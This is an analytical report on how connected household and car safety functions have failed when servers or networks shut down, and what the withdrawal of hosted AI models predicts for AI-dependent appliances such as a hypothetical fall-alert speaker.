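# AI appliances and the withdrawal of hosted models: what the end of support for connected devices predicts

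## Connected devices, hosted models and the argument from one to the other

An AI appliance is a physical consumer product, meant to last for years, that uses an AI model for some of its functions. The device maker sells the appliance and is responsible to its owner. The model may run inside the appliance or on computers belonging to a different company, the model provider, which sells access to the model over the internet and decides how long it stays available. In the second case, the provider can withdraw the model while the appliance itself is still in perfect working order.

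Household products such as thermostats, cameras, locks and alarms have relied on remote servers for years, and some makers have shut those servers down while the devices themselves still worked. These shutdowns are an obvious starting point for predicting what will happen to AI appliances, though it is less clear how much of that record applies to them.

### What a connected device depends on

*Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a staff paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, defines a connected device as one that needs software or an accompanying app to connect to the internet and perform some feature. The staff looked at 64 categories of these products, including light bulbs, toasters, smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors, blood glucose monitors and medical alert systems. Unlike a product with no connection, a connected one can become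 useless before it physically fails.

Part of a connected device's software is stored in the device itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines firmware as programs and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, in a way that prevents them from changing while the programs run. Firmware therefore changes only when someone installs an update, and otherwise keeps following the same instructions for as long as the chips last.

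The rest of the software runs elsewhere. A cloud service is a program on remote computers that stores the device's recordings, relays commands from the owner's phone, recognises speech or sends out alerts. For this reason NIST defines a connected product as the device together with any hub, companion app and "backend", meaning the cloud service. NIST (2021) gives the example of a smart bulb that has lost its connection. It may still light up in one colour, but its owner can no longer change the colour.

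Deciding which remote parts belong to the product is harder than the bulb example suggests. A NIST draft proposed counting a component as part of the product if disconnecting it would break the product's function. Consumer Reports (2025), the American consumer organisation, objected that "product functionality" is a slippery concept, since someone could argue that a connected thermostat still functions if the owner can work it by hand. Someone could make the same argument about a safety device, for example that a speaker with fall detection still functions as a speaker when it can no longer recognise a fall.

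Two dates matter to the owner. End of support is the date after which the vendor issues no more updates or fixes. The support period is the time for which the vendor promises them or the law requires them. End of service is the date after which the remote computers stop responding to the device. After end of support alone, the owner can still change the bulb's colour from the phone, but nobody repairs newly discovered security holes. After end of service, the bulb stays permanently in the condition NIST described. Without updates, a device may also lose access to a service that still runs for newer products, because, as the FTC staff point out, updates often keep a device able to connect at all.

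### Hosted models and their names

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the provider's computers and that customers reach through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider stores the model as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the model produces the right outputs on many examples. The weights then stay fixed and determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of an answer.

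Anyone who has a model's file can run the model for as long as they have a suitable computer. *DESAMO* (Choi, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a smart-home device for older people that runs a small audio model on its own computer, with no cloud connection, so no provider can withdraw the model. The device checks the sounds of the home at regular intervals for falls and cries for help. The model takes up 3.45 gigabytes and needs about 5.3 seconds to respond.

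Customers of a hosted model usually don't have a copy of it, so they have nothing to keep when it is retired. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, a study of how software projects cope with withdrawn models, contrasts this with a software library, where a developer can keep an old copy. The designers of one care-home robot already seem concerned about this dependence. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot that converses through the hosted GPT Realtime API, and lists moving this work to local computers, partly to rely less on the cloud, as future work.

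An API call is a single request to a hosted model. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, spell out what one contains. The two are founders of Senecta, a company developing a home monitor, and their prototype watches a room through a microphone and a thermal camera, which registers warm bodies but not faces. Each of its requests to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash consists of:

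- the name of the model, gemini-3.8-flash;
- a short video clip, with sound where there is any;
- a fixed text that gives the clip's length and the moment that triggered it;
- a three-line instruction on when to report a fall;
- a blank form that the answer must fill in;
- settings, among them the "temperature", which governs how much chance enters into the answer and which Senecta keeps at zero.

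The model name in a request determines which weights produce the answer. A pinned version is a name that the provider ties to one fixed model. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. Google's alias gemini-flash-latest gets "hot-swapped" with every new release, with two weeks' notice by email if the change is breaking. Its gemini-3.6-flash refers to one specific model, though Google says only that stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is also an alias. Requests for it go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, according to a July 2026 entry in the company's *Changelog*.

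A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but Anthropic warns that the programs that route requests, screen them for safety and pick the words of the answer can still change under the same name, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Pinning also does not make a model last longer. A provider first deprecates a model by announcing that it will be withdrawn, and the model keeps working for a time. The provider then retires the model, which stops responding to ordinary requests. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", has set the same date, December 11, 2026, for the name gpt-5 and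 for its dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07.

### One request, from the microphone to the phone call

A hypothetical home fall-alert speaker, designed to last ten years, stands in the living room of an older person who lives alone. When it picks up a sound that might be a fall, it queries a hosted model about whether to call for help. The need for such a device is real. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 who had falls, in which roughly four in five were at least once unable to get up without help, and three in ten spent an hour or more on the floor. Call alarms were widely available, but in most falls nobody used one.

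The speaker's microphone runs all the time. Sending all the sound to a model would cost too much, so a simple program called a gate selects the moments worth checking. Senecta's gate is triggered by a sharp sound together with movement in the thermal picture, or by a large movement alone. The model receives a clip that normally runs from three seconds before the trigger to fifteen seconds after it, and receives nothing if a fall does not trigger the gate.

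The clip then goes to the device maker's server rather than straight to the provider, because each request needs an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to load the key on a server and never to expose it in software that runs on the user's side, which includes software on the speaker. The server adds the key, the instruction, the form and the model's name. The maker can change any of these without changing the speaker, as Senecta did in early October 2026 when it replaced its instruction.

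The provider's own software handles the request before and after it reaches the model. This software includes the filter, which screens requests or answers for content the provider does not allow. The model fills in the form, which in Senecta's case has three fields: where the person ended up, whether there was a fall, and the reason. Ordinary code on the maker's side then applies a last rule. If the model reports a fall but the person ended up on furniture, Senecta's system treats it as a heavy sit and does nothing. For any other reported fall, it plays a spoken "Are you okay?" in the room. The hypothetical speaker then places a call.

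| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Microphone, gate and firmware | Device maker; the owner chooses where the speaker stands |
| Home internet connection | Owner and internet company |
| Server, instruction, form, choice of model name | Device maker |
| Key check, routing and filter | Model provider |
| Model weights and how long the model stays available | Model provider |
| Final rule and the decision to call | Device maker |

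The speaker thus depends on two remote services, run by two companies. It also costs money to run. Junca and Junca put the list price of reviewing a typical home clip at $0.0091, and their system produced 395 clips in 76 hours of ordinary living. That is a little over a dollar a day, or roughly $400 a year for one room. A finished product would presumably cost less to run than a research prototype, but firmware, once installed, costs its maker nothing each time it runs.

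### The argument

The case for expecting AI appliances to repeat the history of connected devices has four premises:

1. When remote support ends, a device loses the safety functions that depended on it, though its hardware still works.
2. Providers withdraw hosted models sooner than appliances wear out.
3. An appliance's tested safety behaviour belongs to the particular model and services with which its maker tested it.
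4. Makers do not reliably manage the change in time.

The conclusion is that AI appliances will lose tested safety behaviour while people are still using them, often without the owner knowing.

"Tested behaviour" here means how a complete configuration, including its model, instructions, settings and filters, performed in the tests the maker relied on when it decided to release it. For the speaker, that might be the share of staged falls it recognised and the number of false calls it made in a week. A new model could answer every request promptly and still do worse on both.

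The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If hosted models outlasted appliances, the speaker would wear out before losing its model. If any competent model behaved like the one before it, the maker could swap models much as a householder changes a battery. If makers moved in good time to a replacement they had tested, the owner would lose nothing. The history of connected devices is most relevant to the first premise, and it applies to the speaker only if a hosted model is remote support in the same sense as an older device's cloud service.

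The path of the request explains why the owner of the speaker may not know that the model has changed. The small light and familiar voice that the owner notices can both come from hardware and firmware in the room, so they need not change when requests go to a different model, or to no model at all.

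## How connected devices lose safety functions when support ends

The first premise is that when remote support for a device ends, the device loses the safety functions that depended on it. This is close to true by definition. The history of connected devices helps answer the less obvious questions of how many safety functions depend on something outside the device, and how often anyone restores the ones that are lost.

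People use "end of support" for four different losses. In the one that seems mildest, fixes stop but the device keeps working. The usual worry is hacking, as Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* warns, but a fault that nobody can repair may also disable a safety function directly. On October 20, 2025, the Australian carrier Telstra reported that some older Samsung phones might fail to reach Triple Zero, the national emergency number, when only Vodafone's network was available. Software updates fixed many of the phones, but about 49,000 others could not be fixed this way, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026).

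In other cases, remote functions stop while local ones keep working. On August 1, 2023, Hive, a smart-home brand of British Gas, cut off its Nano 1 hub, which connected a home's Hive devices to the company's servers. According to Hive's *Product News*, owners who didn't buy a newer hub lost control through the app but could still run their heating as they would with a standard wireless thermostat.

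Sometimes the whole device stops. Hive's View cameras and its HomeShield burglar alarm did so on August 1, 2025.

Finally, a vendor can stay in business while infrastructure its product needs disappears. On November 1, 2022, many Toyota cars in the United States lost the ability to call for help after a crash, because mobile carriers were closing the 3G networks the cars used. Toyota could still answer its customers' questions, and its *3G NETWORK RETIREMENT* attributes the loss to "factors beyond our control".

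### When the vendor ends the service

Belkin, an American electronics company, shut down the cloud service and app for its Wemo household devices on January 31, 2026. Some of the devices kept working because they could receive commands another way. Wemo products that used Thread, a low-power radio network that links devices within the home, worked as before. Wi-Fi products compatible with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices from an iPhone or other Apple device, also kept working if the owner had connected them to HomeKit before the shutdown.

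Belkin's *Wemo Support Ending* (2026) lists 27 affected products and marks only eight as compatible with HomeKit. Those eight are mostly light switches, dimmers and plugs. The other 19 include two heaters, a humidifier, an air purifier, a slow cooker, a motion sensor and a Wi-Fi baby monitor. So an owner could still switch off a lamp from another room, but not a heater. The baby monitor presumably became useless, since it was designed to send sound to a phone.

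Most of the products without HomeKit were old. Belkin last sold the heaters in 2016 and the baby monitor in June 2017. But it sold one plug without HomeKit until July 2022 and one light switch without it until December 2022, just over three years before the shutdown.

Belkin warned that owners would not be able to set up or reconfigure devices through HomeKit after the cutoff. One owner can therefore keep functions that another loses on an identical plug, because only the first read an email in January. Even a plug that survives the cutoff may permanently lose its remote functions if its owner later has to set it up again.

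Hive gave much longer notice. In 2022 it announced that its cameras and HomeShield would work for three more years, its leak sensor until September 1, 2023, and the sound detection service on its Hub 360 until December 31, 2022. According to Which?'s *Hive security cameras and Homeshield to be discontinued*, shops including John Lewis and Currys were still selling the affected products after the announcement, even the leak sensor, which had little more than a year left. MoneySavingExpert (2022) reported that the devices couldn't be used with other providers, "so once they stop working that's it", and that Hive offered refunds only for faulty ones.

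Hive's HomeShield system stopped working when the company withdrew support, even though its sirens, keypads and sensors were all inside the house. In principle, a door sensor can set off a siren in the hall without relying on anything outside the house. The location of a product's parts is therefore a poor guide to what the product depends on.

The Hub 360 is a closer precedent for the fall-alert speaker than any of the cameras. It lost the service that recognised sounds, so it could no longer detect signs of trouble, but it still connected to the home's other Hive devices. Hive told owners they could go on enjoying all its "key features".

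A safety function can also become conditional on payment, as happened with Futurehome, a Norwegian company. *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee* (Rojas, 2026) cites an account that Futurehome had sold its hub to 38,000 households with a promise of no subscription fees. The company went bankrupt on May 20, 2025. According to a company notice quoted by Slashdot, former owners of Futurehome and another firm, Sikom Connect, bought the platform in equal shares. The new operator, FHSD Connect, introduced a subscription on June 26. It first cost 1,188 Norwegian kroner (about $117) a year and now costs 1,380. Households that don't pay lose the app's controls and automations after a four-week trial.

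Techdirt's *Smart Home Device Maker Renders Devices Dumb* noted that Futurehome's range included fire and carbon monoxide alarms. Futurehome's *FAQ Subscription* gives technical instructions for these alarms. It tells owners who don't intend to pay to turn off the fire-alarm service in the app before the trial ends, then check that the alarms have the right "Z-Wave associations", which are radio links that connect devices directly, without a hub. If the links exist, smoke in the kitchen still sets off the alarm in the bedroom. If they are missing, the FAQ tells owners to contact support, though Futurehome now reserves phone and chat support for subscribers. Either way, the owner stops getting phone notifications.

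Insteon, another maker of smart-home hubs, adopted similar terms in 2022. Its *What to expect if you don't purchase a subscription* (2022) warns that customers who don't pay cannot use the app to control the hub, even locally. In both cases the remote computers kept running for other customers, so for a household that didn't pay, the end of service was a decision about its account alone.

### When the network goes

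When a car with automatic crash notification detects a serious collision, for example because an airbag inflates, its built-in cellular unit contacts an operator and sends the car's location. The operator can then ask for an ambulance. If the cellular network or the operator's service shuts down, the car can still detect a collision, but the unit can no longer reach the operator.

When American carriers closed their 3G networks during 2022, millions of cars could lose automatic crash notification, according to Consumer Reports' *3G Wireless Network Shutdown Means Your Car May Lose Automatic Crash Notification*. Some carmakers had installed 3G units as recently as the 2021 model year, although they knew the networks would close. Roger Lanctot, a connected-car consultant, said they did this because they chose the cheapest units they could find.

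Toyota's affected models ranged from the 2010 Prius to the 2019 4Runner. Their Safety Connect service lost automatic collision notification, the emergency button, roadside assistance and the stolen-vehicle locator, and Toyota offered no retrofit. The built-in navigation was unaffected. Nissan and Infiniti cars had lost crash notification earlier, on February 22. Hyundai gave some newer cars a free update but left out about 22,000 others.

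Unlike some other makers, General Motors kept its OnStar service running. In October 2021 it began sending out over-the-air software updates that let OnStar work on the newer network. According to OnStar's *3G network sunset FAQ*, a small percentage of cars could no longer carry a voice call afterwards. The operator still received the location of those cars and tried to ring the driver's phone, and if the car had detected a crash, OnStar requested emergency services automatically.

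Honda also had an update, but owners had to make sure it was installed. Honda's *Multi-Model 3G OTA TCU Software Update Needed by August 22, 2022* (2022), a letter to people who had missed the original February deadline, said that their cars could not contact an operator after a collision. The update took about 20 minutes to install and would restore this function. After August 22, owners could restore it only by paying for a new cellular unit, which Consumer Reports had said could cost up to $900.

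Audi arranged for eligible owners to get a plug-in device from another company, and Volkswagen offered a similar one to some owners for $295. Ford and Mazda had never used a built-in cellular unit to place the call. Their cars use the driver's own phone, which people replace far more often than a car.

Canadian drivers will face the same loss when Toyota ends Safety Connect there on February 1, 2027, a month before it expects the last Canadian 3G networks to close. The affected cars include the 2018 and 2019 Camry, and again there is no retrofit. Toyota's American customers had lost the service more than four years earlier, but that warning didn't help because the Canadian cars were already on the road with units that nobody could upgrade.

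### An alarm that doesn't need a server

Google's Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, is the best example of a connected safety device that keeps working after its maker discontinues it. 9to5Google (2025) reported in late March 2025 that Google was discontinuing the alarm. Google only stopped production, and existing alarms would work as before until their expiry dates and still receive software and security updates. 9to5Google contrasted this with Nest Secure, a burglar alarm whose existing systems Google had disabled the year before.

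That promise covers the full life of the hardware. To meet certification standards, owners must replace a second-generation Nest Protect ten years after its manufacture, according to Google's *How to replace your Nest Protect after expiration*. An alarm made in early 2025 should therefore have support until 2035.

The design matters more than the promise, though, because companies can break promises. Google's *Troubleshoot when Nest Protect disconnects or is offline* explains that an alarm without Wi-Fi still detects smoke and carbon monoxide, sounds, and sets off the other Nest Protects in the house. It can set off the others because the alarms communicate directly with one another. The owner loses the alarm's history and, more importantly, phone alerts.

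The Nest service has not yet been shut down for good, so the evidence is Google's description of what happens when the Wi-Fi fails. A shutdown should affect the alarm in much the same way. The siren is the safety function for people asleep in the house, but losing the phone alert also matters, because the alert may be the safety function for someone at work whose elderly father is asleep there.

### What decides whether a safety function survives

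Whether a safety function survives the end of support depends most on where the device computes it. The Nest Protect contains everything it needs to detect smoke and sound an alarm. The door lock Google made with Yale needed a separate product to connect to the internet, and when Nest Secure ended, some owners needed a different connector to keep the lock online. If the lock goes offline, it stops responding to the app, but Google says the keypad still works.

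A device can also lose a safety function because its maker doesn't control the network it depends on. Toyota could not keep a 3G network open, and telecare alarms are an even plainer example. Older and disabled people use these alarms to summon help, typically by pressing a button that places a call over the home's landline. Between August 2022 and December 2023, the British telephone company Virgin Media was moving customers from analogue to digital lines. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, found that the company had failed to identify and record its telecare customers properly, and had disconnected some who didn't respond to its messages, although it knew the risks. While disconnected, their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. The alarms themselves may have had no faults, and their makers had not ended support. Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million.

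It also matters whether another controller can take over. Apple's app took over for some Wemo switches. Futurehome's devices use open radio standards, so many may work with another company's hub, though Futurehome doesn't guarantee it. No other controller could take over Hive's cameras.

Almost all of these rescues depended on the owner doing something by a certain date. Wemo owners had to set up HomeKit, Honda drivers had to install an update, and Futurehome households had to check the radio links between their smoke alarms. This can be difficult for the people who most need a safety device. Virgin Media's telecare customers were by definition people who might need help, and the company disconnected those who had not responded. It has since replaced disconnection with repeated attempts to reach them, and contacted 42,991 telecare customers in a later campaign.

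The hypothetical fall-alert speaker does poorly by these standards because it relies on a hosted model outside the home to identify falls, and several companies can break its connection to that model. It is easier to move to another controller than a Hive camera is, because the maker can switch models on its own server without the owner doing anything. However, the new model might not recognise the same falls.

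### How an owner would notice

If a camera stops showing pictures, its owner notices the first time they check it. The loss of a safety function is harder to notice, because most safety functions are silent nearly all the time. Owners of Hive's leak sensor stopped receiving leak notifications after September 1, 2023, but a household without leaks would have seen no change.

Some makers built in a signal that shows when a connected service is unavailable. A Nest Protect that has lost its Wi-Fi glows yellow during its nightly check, appears as "Offline" in the app, and may announce the problem aloud when someone presses its button. Toyota drivers in Canada can check a green light beside the emergency button, which is off when there is no Safety Connect. Hive's trial device for monitoring boilers had a light that was to go out when the company stopped monitoring.

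| Safety function | What it needed from outside | What happened without it | Sign for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest Protect's siren | Nothing | It still sounds | Yellow light and "Offline" in the app for the lost connection |
| Futurehome's linked smoke alarms | Nothing, if direct links exist | They still sound together | Locked app, but nothing that obviously reveals a missing link |
| Hive's HomeShield alarm | Hive's support | It stopped | Three years' notice, then a dead system |
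| Toyota's crash notification | 3G network and an operator | It stopped | Green light goes out (Canadian cars) |
| Emergency calls on some older Samsung phones | A network compatible with the phone's software | They could fail | None in ordinary use |

The Samsung phones are the worst case in the table because they made ordinary calls, so their owners had good reason to think emergency calls would work too. Hardly anyone tests this, and the authorities don't want them to. When Australia's carriers closed their 3G networks in October 2024, they contacted customers directly, partly to prevent large numbers of test calls to emergency operators.

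Under a rule introduced in Australia in 2024, carriers must identify phones that cannot reach Triple Zero, notify the customers and stop serving the phones. They blocked about 276,000 immediately after the shutdown. Blocking alerts owners to a loss they might not have noticed, so they know to replace the phone, although it seems harsh because a phone that can still make other calls is better than none. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, has since revised the rule. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* reports that testing had found some phones repairable, while others may have failed only because of temporary network problems.

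No comparable rule required Hive, Belkin or Futurehome to switch off a product that had lost only its safety function. Owners had to rely on notices, which go to whoever registered the device. That may not be the person now living with it, particularly after a house sale or when an adult child set up the account for a parent.

### Convenience and safety

For the most part, these shutdowns took away convenience rather than safety functions. Most of Belkin's 27 products are switches, plugs and small appliances, and many of them still work by hand. The latest case is similar. MobileSyrup's *Ecobee to end Switch+ smart light switch features, offers compensation* (2026) reported that ecobee, a maker of smart thermostats, will turn off the smart features of its Switch+ light switch in 2027 and compensate owners. Counting every shutdown as a safety failure would greatly overstate the number of safety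 failures.

But the 3G shutdown suggests that companies often don't protect safety functions when they decide what to keep, which makes the objection less reassuring. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Jeep and other brands, offered owners of certain cars a 4G upgrade from $10 a month that preserved some remote convenience features but not crash notification or the emergency button. In the affected Toyotas, navigation kept working but the crash call did not. In both cases, technology and cost determined what survived, and the importance of the function seems to have mattered little.

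One reason the older record mostly shows lost conveniences is that makers of traditional safety devices mostly kept detection inside the product and used the internet for extras such as phone alerts. Losing the internet service therefore removed only those extras. When an appliance uses a hosted model to detect falls, the detection itself happens outside the home. The mild effects of ending support for smart plugs and thermostats are therefore weak evidence that the effects would be mild for the speaker, which most closely resembles Hive's sound detection and the telecare alarm.

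### Evidence of injury

Reports of actual deaths exist, but they concern changes to telephone networks, and the causal link is uncertain in each.

On November 13, 2025, a TPG Telecom customer in Sydney died after trying and failing to reach Triple Zero on an older Samsung phone. TPG learned of the incident from the ambulance service and said its network had been working, as Royes (2025) reported in *TPG Telecom says Sydney person died*. The company's early investigation attributed the failure to outdated software on the phone. The affected phones could use 4G but switched to 3G for emergency calls, where there was no network, according to Michael West Media's *Another triple-zero failure death adds to telco trouble*. Davis (2025), in *Person dies after Triple Zero failure on outdated Samsung phone*, presents the death as a result of the failed call, but TPG's finding covers only why the call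 failed, not whether an ambulance would have arrived in time.

A similar call had failed on September 24, 2025, in Wentworth Falls, west of Sydney, and again a person died. The Department of Infrastructure said it could not establish from the information it had whether the calls were made before or after the death, or who made them. Because of privacy rules, the department, which oversees the emergency number, typically isn't told what happened to a particular caller, so it may never find out.

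The department also treats the Samsung fault as separate from the problem that led carriers to block phones in 2024. The blocked phones could not have reached Triple Zero at all, while the Samsung phones could still reach it through some networks. Samsung told a parliamentary inquiry that it had updated 1.6 million phones and that about 98,000 that needed an update were still connecting to Australian networks, according to iTnews' *Samsung*.

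In Britain, ISPreview links the Virgin Media case to earlier reports that two vulnerable customers had died. When Ofcom announced the fine, it cited "a direct risk of harm" to thousands of people but did not mention any deaths. According to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*, neither Ofcom nor Virgin Media has disclosed exactly how many customers were affected or for how long.

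There is no comparable evidence for shutdowns by the makers of household devices. None of the accounts of Wemo, Hive and Futurehome described above reports an injury, but this is weak evidence that nobody was hurt. Belkin and Hive wrote their notices to tell customers about dates, and the British consumer groups wrote about Hive in 2022, three years before its alarms stopped working. Such harm would also be hard to trace, because someone investigating a break-in or a flood looks for the burglar or the burst pipe and has little reason to ask whether a sensor used to send warnings.

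## How long hosted models last and what happens when they are withdrawn

The second premise is that providers withdraw hosted models sooner than appliances wear out. When Hive decided in 2022 to end support for its cameras, it gave owners three years' notice. Most of the language models that providers retired in 2025 and 2026 had been on sale for less than three years.

### What providers promise

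The notice OpenAI promises before withdrawing a model depends on the kind of model. Generally available models, which are offered for ordinary commercial use, get at least six months. Specialised variants and image generators get three months. Preview models, which are early releases for customers to try, may get only about two weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Anthropic also gives each new model a tentative earliest retirement date, about a year after release. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, but every announcement since December 2025 has given between 60 and 62 days.

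Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through a service called Microsoft Foundry. When it launches a model, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions. It stops accepting new customers for the model after 12 months and reminds existing customers at least 60 days before the model is retired.

Google sells its models through two channels, the Gemini API for developers and Google Cloud for larger businesses. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. In the Gemini API's changelog, Google has given more than three months' notice for some generally available models and none for others.

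| Provider | Notice | Life of language models | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, three months or about two weeks, by class | About 12 to 30 months for GPT-4o and later general models | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months for models retired since October 2025 | Requests fail (error 404) |
| Microsoft | Date known from launch, reminder 60 days before | 18 months by rule | Requests fail (error 410) or a different model answers |
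| Google Cloud | Date announced after a successor appears | Usually 12 months or more | Requests fail (error 404) |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to 103 days | From 56 days to about 17 months | Often a different model answers |

Some of these promises have exceptions. OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can order an "emergency retirement" if a model has compliance or security problems. A maker of fall alarms could therefore lose its model at short notice because of a problem unrelated to falls.

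These notices go to the companies that pay for the model. The owner of a fall-alert speaker gets no notice unless the device maker passes it on.

### How reliable the dates are

Providers often keep to the dates they announce. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would shut down several old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on October 23, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that it did.

GPT-4o is a less reassuring case. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on January 14, 2027. All four are generally available, so OpenAI's policy required six months' notice, but it gave three. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the notice gives no reason, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained it anywhere else. The policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't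 invoke that exception in the notice. Two weeks earlier, it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months, so GPT-4o will be shut down first even though its customers were told later.

Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist compiled from the vendors' own pages on November 26, still listed the January date. According to the checklist, OpenAI also brought forward its cutoff for fine-tuning, in which customers train their own variants of a model, from January 6, 2027, to December 15. This would matter to a maker that had trained a variant on recordings of falls, because a fine-tuned model shuts down along with the model it is based on, and the maker might have no way to train a successor at OpenAI.

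Google's Gemini 2.5 models show how hard it can be to plan around a retirement date. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed October 16, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for the main models. In August, Google removed the shutdown dates from the Gemini API's pages, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On September 18, Google announced that the models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice". But it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on November 2 and began redirecting requests for them to other models on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

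The retirement date can also depend on where the maker buys the model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked why one Google platform listed no shutdown date for that model while the other listed October 20, 2026. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's date for it. Providers occasionally postpone a retirement. In September, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that it would keep an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, available for more than five months past its original date.

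### How long models have actually lasted

Many model names include an approximate release date, which can be used to work out how long the model lasted. On OpenAI's own platform, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months, GPT-4.1 21 months and GPT-5 16 months. GPT-5.4 nano, released in March 2026, will have lasted just over a year.

Model lifetimes may not be shrinking as fast as they appear to be in that sequence. A model released in 2026 can be on a list of withdrawals by now only if its life was short, and any that last longer are missing from the list.

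Anthropic's record doesn't have this problem because the company has retired every model it released before October 2025, including the long-lived ones. Of the models with a date in their names, Claude Haiku 3 lasted longest, at a little over 25 months, and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly 12 months.

A few models elsewhere lasted longer. OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 available for 40 months. Its speech-recognition model whisper-1, also from 2023, will have lasted nearly four years when it shuts down in February 2027. Microsoft also keeps embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can search it, available for longer. This may be because a customer that changes embedding models usually has to convert its whole archive again.

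Model weights don't wear out, so providers have no technical need to retire a model after 18 months. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. Providers could therefore keep models available for longer if customers paid enough, and some already sell continued access to particular customers. But even four years is less than half the life of a ten-year appliance. On current evidence, the second premise is true by a wide margin.

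### Two endings

The reply to a web request starts with a three-digit code that shows whether the request succeeded. Requests to a retired model get code 404 ("not found") from Anthropic's API and 410 ("gone") from Microsoft's. In both cases no model processes the request, so the speaker's recording of a possible fall goes unexamined.

The other outcome is automatic replacement, in which a different model answers. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved customers with standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on standard deployments in the eight regions involved, so customers could have tried the new model beforehand only on Microsoft's global service, not on the regional service they used.

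Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026, calling it its "most intelligent workhorse model yet". Fifty-six days later, on October 8, Google announced that it had deprecated the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same day, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, then less than five months old, to 3.6 Flash. Business customers had more time. On November 16, Google Cloud still listed both 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported for one of its services.

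Gemini 4 Argon is another example. Google released it on October 13 as its most capable model. According to Releasebot, Google announced on December 1 that requests for Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, which gives Argon a life of 63 days. Replacements sometimes come from a different product line. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to a Flash model, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to a Flash-Lite model.

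#### Who gets to choose

Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose what happens when a model is replaced or retired, using a setting called versionUpgradeOption. A deployment can move to a new model as soon as Microsoft makes one the default, or only when the old model retires. If the customer turns automatic upgrades off, the deployment returns errors after the old model retires. Microsoft says customers who choose the first option get at least two weeks' notice of a new default.

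Not every customer has this choice. Customers who rent reserved capacity have to move their deployments themselves. For preview models, Microsoft decides whether to move users to a replacement or shut the model down. At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests for a retired model normally fail. Google's announcements about Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon mention no way to refuse the replacement.

#### Why both are dangerous

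The device maker can easily notice an error, because requests from every speaker start failing at the same moment and an engineer watching the error count should know within minutes. Until someone fixes the problem, though, no speaker can recognise a fall, and the people at home may see no sign that anything is wrong.

When a withdrawn model is replaced automatically, the speakers keep working, and the maker's server still receives replies with the form filled in. The new model may well be better overall, but the maker has no test results for it, and there is no error to prompt anyone to run the tests.

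Replacing a withdrawn model with a worse one can do more harm than a complete outage, because people may take much longer to notice the problem. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 speakers that detect falls, and each owner has one serious fall a year, or about 27 falls a day in total. If errors stop the service for three days, the speakers miss around 80 falls. If a replacement model misses five in every hundred falls that the old one would have caught, and nobody notices for a year, they miss 500. These numbers are invented, and a replacement could just as well catch more falls than the old model.

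Automatic replacement can also cause errors, because a new model may not accept requests written for the old one. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 customers to newer models, it warned them of "breaking" changes, including the removal of temperature and similar settings. Anthropic has removed the same settings from the latest version of its API, which rejects any request that sets a temperature. Senecta's requests to Google include a temperature setting.

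A slower replacement could also cause trouble. Google told Argon's customers that Carbon may take longer over complex tasks and advised them to check their timeouts, the limits on how long a program waits for a reply. If the speaker's server stopped waiting after ten seconds, it would miss a correct answer that arrived after twelve. The maker also pays the replacement's price, even if it would not have chosen that model.

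### What an alias does in practice

The provider keeps an alias pointed at a working model, so a maker who uses one accepts automatic replacement in advance, and more often than with a fixed model. Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a new model on January 21, 2026 and again on May 19. The January move was to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so a product that used the alias began to depend on a preview model without its maker changing anything.

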